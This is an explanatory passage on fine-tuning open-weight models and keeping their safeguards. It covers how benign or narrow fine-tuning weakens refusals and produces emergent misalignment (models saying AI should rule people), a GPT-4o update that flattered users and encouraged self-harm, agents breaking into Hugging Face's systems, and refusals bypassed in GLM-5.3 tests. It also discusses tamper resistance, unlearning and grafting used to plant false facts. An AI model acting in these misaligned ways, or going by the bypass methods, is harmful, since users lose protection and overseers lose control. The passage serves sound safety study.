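Even an add-on can be hard to train if the software isn't ready. In 2026 the company Workshop Labs set out to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot with about a trillion weights. Moonshot had published the base and finished weights, but the European Open Source AI Index records that it had released only parts of its training code, such as the optimiser.

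A member of the team, posting as addiefoote8, wrote that Hugging Face's standard libraries would have been "messy to work with" for this model. A colleague called the open-source software for big models "pretty abysmal". The team instead started from PrimeRL, a public training framework, added Kimi's architecture and checked the results against Moonshot's online service.

Its first version was slow because it split every weight matrix among the processors and collected the pieces whenever a layer needed them. This is wasteful for a model that has hundreds of experts and uses only a few at a time. The team switched to keeping whole experts on particular processors and sending the tokens to them. With this and many smaller changes, training on one machine with eight H200s went from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second, enough to cut the time for a dataset of 100 million tokens from more than nine days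 to about four hours.

It is reasonable to object that this is ordinary engineering. New architectures always need new software, and the 53-fold gain is over the team's own first attempt, not over the best alternative. Public tools have also caught up quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open software for running models, already had reinforcement learning with LoRA working on it. In 12 hours the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. (That starting score is oddly low for such a large model, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish its answers within the test's limits.)

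A release without full training code, like all the open-weight ones that Islam and Zaman audited, leaves outsiders to pay for the ordinary engineering that fine-tuning requires. This work also starts again with each new model design. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their company, Applied Compute, had to rebuild parts of its system before it could offer full fine-tuning of that model. A laboratory with one machine and no specialist engineers will probably have to wait for public tools or rent a service.

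### Skills are easier to add than knowledge

Fine-tuning is good at changing how a model uses what it has already learned. Laubrock added 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a person or by AI, to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Simple classifiers applied to its internal states while it processed the texts gave much the same results as before, so the model had mostly learned to use a distinction it could already make. On students' chat messages, however, the same training led the model to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human. A small dataset can therefore quickly instil a behaviour that is wrong for texts unlike its examples.

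Missing knowledge usually takes more text. The Shenzhen team wanted DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash to handle operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples, once directly and once after continued pretraining on documents about the field. The table shows the results on two tests of turning a described problem into a program that solves it:

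| Training | B4O-Feasible | B4O-ORGEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.47% | 34.26% |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.93% | 48.73% |
| Continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning | 71.22% | 59.39% |

Fine-tuning alone helped more than would be expected if skills and knowledge were strictly separate. Continued pretraining added another 5 to 11 points. The model that received it was also trained on much more text about the subject, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the method from that of the extra text. The full procedure raised V4-Pro's average on four tests from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

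Developers can continue pretraining a model without updating all its weights. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chatbot built on Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes. Its developers first trained low-rank adapters of rank 128 and 64 on 1.9 billion tokens to teach the language, then trained adapters of rank 32 on 40,000 examples to teach the model to converse. They chose a lower rank for the second stage because that stage shapes behaviour and adds little knowledge, and because a large adapter would overfit so few examples.

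Companies do the same on a larger scale. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 with continued pretraining and a large amount of reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Traits that survive post-training

Character may be harder to change than skill. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) trained several models with 3 billion weights each on 500 billion tokens from Olmo 3's corpus. For some models, it added short first-person reflections, written to express the values in a set of principles, to about a tenth of the documents. The reflections made up only about 0.55 per cent of the training text. One model's data included them throughout pretraining, another's only in the last stage, and a third's not at all. All the models then had identical post-training on 300,000 conversations.

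The differences between the models remained. In moral dilemmas, the models trained on the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first. The model trained on them only late ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the model never trained on them. The late-trained model also chose the risky option 19 percentage points more often than the model trained on the reflections throughout. With smaller models and a fifth of the text, that gap was only about 4 points. Timing mattered less for resisting attempts to get round refusals, and adding the reflections late worked at least as well as including them from the start.

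This shows that two models can go through the same post-training and come out with different priorities. It doesn't rule out that other later training could have changed the models' values, because the post-training was only supervised fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues designed it to bring out the character in the reflections. The benefit shrank when the post-training didn't match.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing how the pretraining text described AI affected measures of misaligned behaviour even after post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns in models' internal states that correspond to character traits and appear very early in pretraining. Patterns taken from a base model could still push the finished model's answers towards a trait. If an outsider post-trains V4-Pro's base model, the resulting model will therefore probably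 keep some traits from a corpus that nobody outside DeepSeek has read.

### Why the base model is worth having

Continued pretraining on raw text tends to make a finished assistant worse at following instructions. Repairing the damage means repeating the post-training, but outsiders seldom have the data to do this. Post-training also takes time, and in *Customizing a Large Language Model for VHDL Design of High-Performance Microprocessors* (2025), each round of instruction tuning took 18 hours on 32 GPUs.

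An outsider who has the base model can train it on new text, then add the resulting weight changes to the finished model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56 in the finished one, and the new training moves the base model's weight to 0.53. Adding that change of 0.03 to the finished model's weight gives 0.59. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls this grafting and applies it to tasks such as planting false facts, using Olmo 3's checkpoints among others.

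*GIFT* (2026) reviews several related methods. Some subtract the base model from the finished one and add the difference, 0.06 in this example, to the newly trained base model, which again gives 0.59. Another, Shadow-FT, trains the base model because training a finished model directly can be unstable. An outsider could not recreate V4-Pro's post-training but might be able to carry it over with these methods. They are not guaranteed to work, because they assume that the two changes don't interfere with each other, and larger changes are more likely to interfere.

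People can also use the base model to undo some of the post-training. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) blends the base and finished weights in steps of one eighth, on the theory that instruction tuning damages some knowledge from pretraining. If DeepSeek had published only the finished V4-Pro, outsiders could still train add-ons for it, but they couldn't use any of these methods.

Checkpoints from earlier stages give outsiders more choice about where to start. An outsider who dislikes something Olmo 3 learned in preference training can go back to the fine-tuned version. Changing the model's values may mean going back much further, if the results of Minder and colleagues hold for larger models. Going back further costs more because more training has to be repeated. Repeating the second half of the larger model's pretraining would cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

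### Testing for forgetting

A model that improves at one task often gets worse at others. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Ericsson, 2024) summarises experiments by Biderman and colleagues in which models trained with LoRA learned less about code and mathematics than models given full fine-tuning, but also forgot less of what they had learned before. When the two methods produced the same amount of learning, they also produced about the same amount of forgetting, so LoRA's advantage came mainly from changing the model less. Two models can also score equally on the new task without being equivalent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different mathematical structures.

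To test for forgetting, the outsider runs the original and modified models on the same questions, with the same software and settings. The questions should cover areas that the fine-tuning did not: general knowledge, mathematics, code, other languages and long documents. They should also include harmful requests, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of ordinary texts is a quick first check, but it can miss faults that appear only when the model writes at length, such as the endless repetition in Apertus's copied reasoning.

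Comparing the two models' answers question by question shows changes that the total score can miss. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the modified model gets 60 wrong that the original got right, and 40 right that the original got wrong. The score falls by only 2 percentage points, although 100 results have changed. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time, so evaluators need more questions before they can conclude that the model has forgotten something. Repeating the training with other random seeds shows whether the loss comes from the data or from one unlucky run.

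If the model has forgotten too much, the outsider can train again with a lower learning rate or with general text mixed into the new data. A quicker remedy is to average the modified weights with those of an existing finished model from the same family. Soro's developers got their best Tajik scores by weighting their own model at about 80 per cent and Google's finished Gemma 3 at 20 per cent. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the user can also switch the add-on off for any task it makes worse.

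## Keeping safeguards in a model that anyone can modify

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the user is training it for a harmless task such as writing invoices. A careful user can prevent most of this by testing the model and adding suitable training examples. A user who wants to remove the refusals is much harder to stop, because that user controls the weights and can keep training until the model stops refusing. The developer can make this more difficult, but mostly before publishing the model.

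### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The share of clearly harmful replies rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further.

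A likely reason is that the assistant in such a dataset nearly always does what the user asks, so the model learns to comply. Both models are old, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. Some of those models were closed, but customers could fine-tune them through the company's own service.

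Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions that did not mention the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should rule over people. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a small set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers had selected those questions, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

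Later work in 2025 found the same effect with other data and much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI researchers linked the behaviour to a pattern in the model's internal states that resembled a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the misalignment. These experiments mostly used data that was bad throughout. A hospital whose training data contains a few outdated answers probably runs a smaller risk, but still has good reason to remove them.

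### Fine-tuning without losing the safeguards

A well-meaning user can catch most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Test the original model on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound harmful (such as how to kill a computer process), and on open questions unrelated to the new training data. The last group can reveal the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found.
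2. Check the training data for unsafe code, false advice and hostile answers, and remove them.
3. Mix in examples of good refusals, and of helpful answers to the harmless requests that sound harmful. Keep the test prompts out of this set.
4. Train with a modest learning rate and save checkpoints along the way.
5. Repeat the tests under the same conditions and compare the two models' answers one by one, as when testing for forgetting.
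6. If the refusals have weakened, go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again with more safety examples.

Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that a few hundred safety examples, making up 3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, substantially improved the safety of a Llama model. Models trained on too many began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the tests need both kinds of request. Adding safety examples also reduced the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

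Small differences in the results can matter. Suppose the modified model complies with 9 of 300 harmful requests that the original refused, and refuses none that the original answered. By the same calculation as for forgetting, chance would produce a result this one-sided only 1 time in 256. Even refusing all 300 requests does not rule out a weakened safeguard, since a model that complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

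The third step is harder because DeepSeek has not released its safety prompts. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly which requests V4-Pro learned to refuse or how DeepSeek treated borderline cases, such as questions about how a disease spreads.

The original model can fill part of this gap. An outsider can give it harmful requests from public collections and train the modified model on its refusals. This preserves the original behaviour on the subjects those collections cover, but it also copies the original's mistakes. With V4-Pro, the outsider would have to check that the copied refusals did not include evasive answers about Chinese politics. With Olmo 3, they could reuse the safety examples from the published training data. A repair is therefore possible without the original data, though incomplete, and anyone can still compare the modified model with the original.

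### Why a release can't be recalled

A company that hosts a model can filter requests before they reach the model, filter its answers, and close the accounts of people who keep asking for help with attacks. These safeguards run on the company's computers and are separate from the weights. The developer can publish a filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can leave it out. A published filter is still useful to an honest company that wants to prevent accidents.

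The host can also correct its mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Deleting the official download would make the model harder to find, but people could still use and share the copies they already had.

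Users have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Because people share these copies, only one person has to remove the safeguards for others to use a model without them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. The size of the largest models, such as V4-Pro, offers some protection because few people have the machines to run them. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

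### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals won't reveal that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

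The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

That is still a small amount of training in absolute terms. By the earlier formula for training costs, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens would take about 14 GPU-hours at 25 per cent utilisation and cost about $28. A determined attacker could pay for far more. The text and the expertise to select it might be harder to obtain than the computing power.

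Filtering has other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so one connected to a search engine could look up what it had not learned. Casper and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* filter also removed many harmless documents, and that a filter OpenAI tried on gpt-oss did not work. They think filtering can give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science, but has not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

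Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing everything about software vulnerabilities would probably make a model a worse programming assistant.

Mistakes are also expensive to correct. A developer may discover only after training that the filter missed something, and then have to pay for the whole run again. Outsiders can check the filtering only if the developer has published the corpus.

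### Training a model to resist tampering

After pretraining, developers can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks failed. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the model lost some of its general abilities.

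Qi and other researchers re-examined two of these defences later in 2024 and found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed, could make a successful defence fail. A defence can therefore seem durable simply because its developers tested it against too few attacks. This matters more for a published model than for a hosted one, because an attacker with the weights can try as many variations as they like.

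Another method, called unlearning, is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues conclude that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. In one study they cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent preprint that found that no current approach withstands every tampering attack.

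Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this too much work. Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the network, which the developer could withhold from the release. So far they have managed this only in small models.

### Testing a deliberately misused version

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least estimate how much damage it would do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues) describes the tests.

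The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

Testing the original gpt-oss would have revealed much less, because its refusals would have hidden some of its capabilities. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. Tests of the unmodified model could therefore be most misleading for the largest releases.

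Even this kind of test depends on the testers' skill, and someone with a better training method may get more out of the same weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, shows how large the difference can be. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.2 had been available for download since June. To assess its worst case accurately, testers would have had to predict an improvement that came faster than its own developer expected.

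Comparing a model with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up gradually, because each new release may pass the test by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review the trend across releases.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. A staged release like this gives a few users access first, so the developer can fix problems while it still controls the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

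Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. In a news report that month, Baptista and Chen list a system that screened risky requests, another that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so anyone running their own copy could leave out the two systems.

Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. According to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (凤凰网, 2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service. This condition affects a few very large companies and does little to prevent misuse by anyone else.

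On 17 August, before the weights were available, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In a longer criticism that Anthropic published on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model can build complete attacks on its own and that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards.

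Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. On 17 September, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

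The comparison with Claude is less informative because Anthropic's customers use Claude through a service that the company can monitor and filter, while anyone can retrain GLM-5.3. The decision to publish GLM-5.3's weights mattered more than the strength of its refusals. Stronger refusals would have stopped more casual users, but probably not a skilled group, and one such group could have published an altered copy for everyone else.

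Z.ai defends that decision by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools. Baptista and Chen describe this as a challenge to Anthropic, which had restricted who could use its most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders in that restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

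An incident in July supports Z.ai's argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions triggered the security filters of closed models, Newsroom America reports. Filters that block investigators along with attackers may leave the investigators without help in an emergency.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Both have a commercial interest, as in the dispute over distillation. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Tests of hacking ability can't settle this argument, because it is about who should control the technology. Seger also co-wrote the paper by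 Casper and colleagues, so someone can support open models and still take tampering seriously.

Supporters also compare open models with Linux, the free operating system, whose large community finds and repairs flaws. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for repairing them. Outsiders can test GLM-5.3 in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, but a corrected version helps only the people who install it, and attackers have no reason to.

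How long closed models can protect defenders is also uncertain. Before GLM-5.3 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Keeping a model closed may therefore give defenders a few months to repair their software. Z.ai's two-week delay gave them much less time. Nobody has measured whether GLM-5.3 has helped attackers more than defenders.

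### A risk framework for open-weight releases

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get it to do after further training. Because nobody can control an open-weight model after its release, the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous capability for these models than for closed ones. The assessment also covers how well society could withstand the harm, for instance whether companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences.

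The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even for copies with their safeguards removed | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release |

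Tse and colleagues say that testing a deliberately misused version of a model is necessary before an open-weight release, and that auditors need full access to the weights. Following this advice would be a clear improvement on testing only the original model. But the framework is voluntary, and because it relies on an overall judgement instead of numerical limits, two developers could put the same model in different zones.

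It presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release but doesn't say which zone the model belonged in or give results from a misused version, so readers can't tell whether Z.ai's own release met the standard. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to hosting sites, security teams and other outside groups, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.
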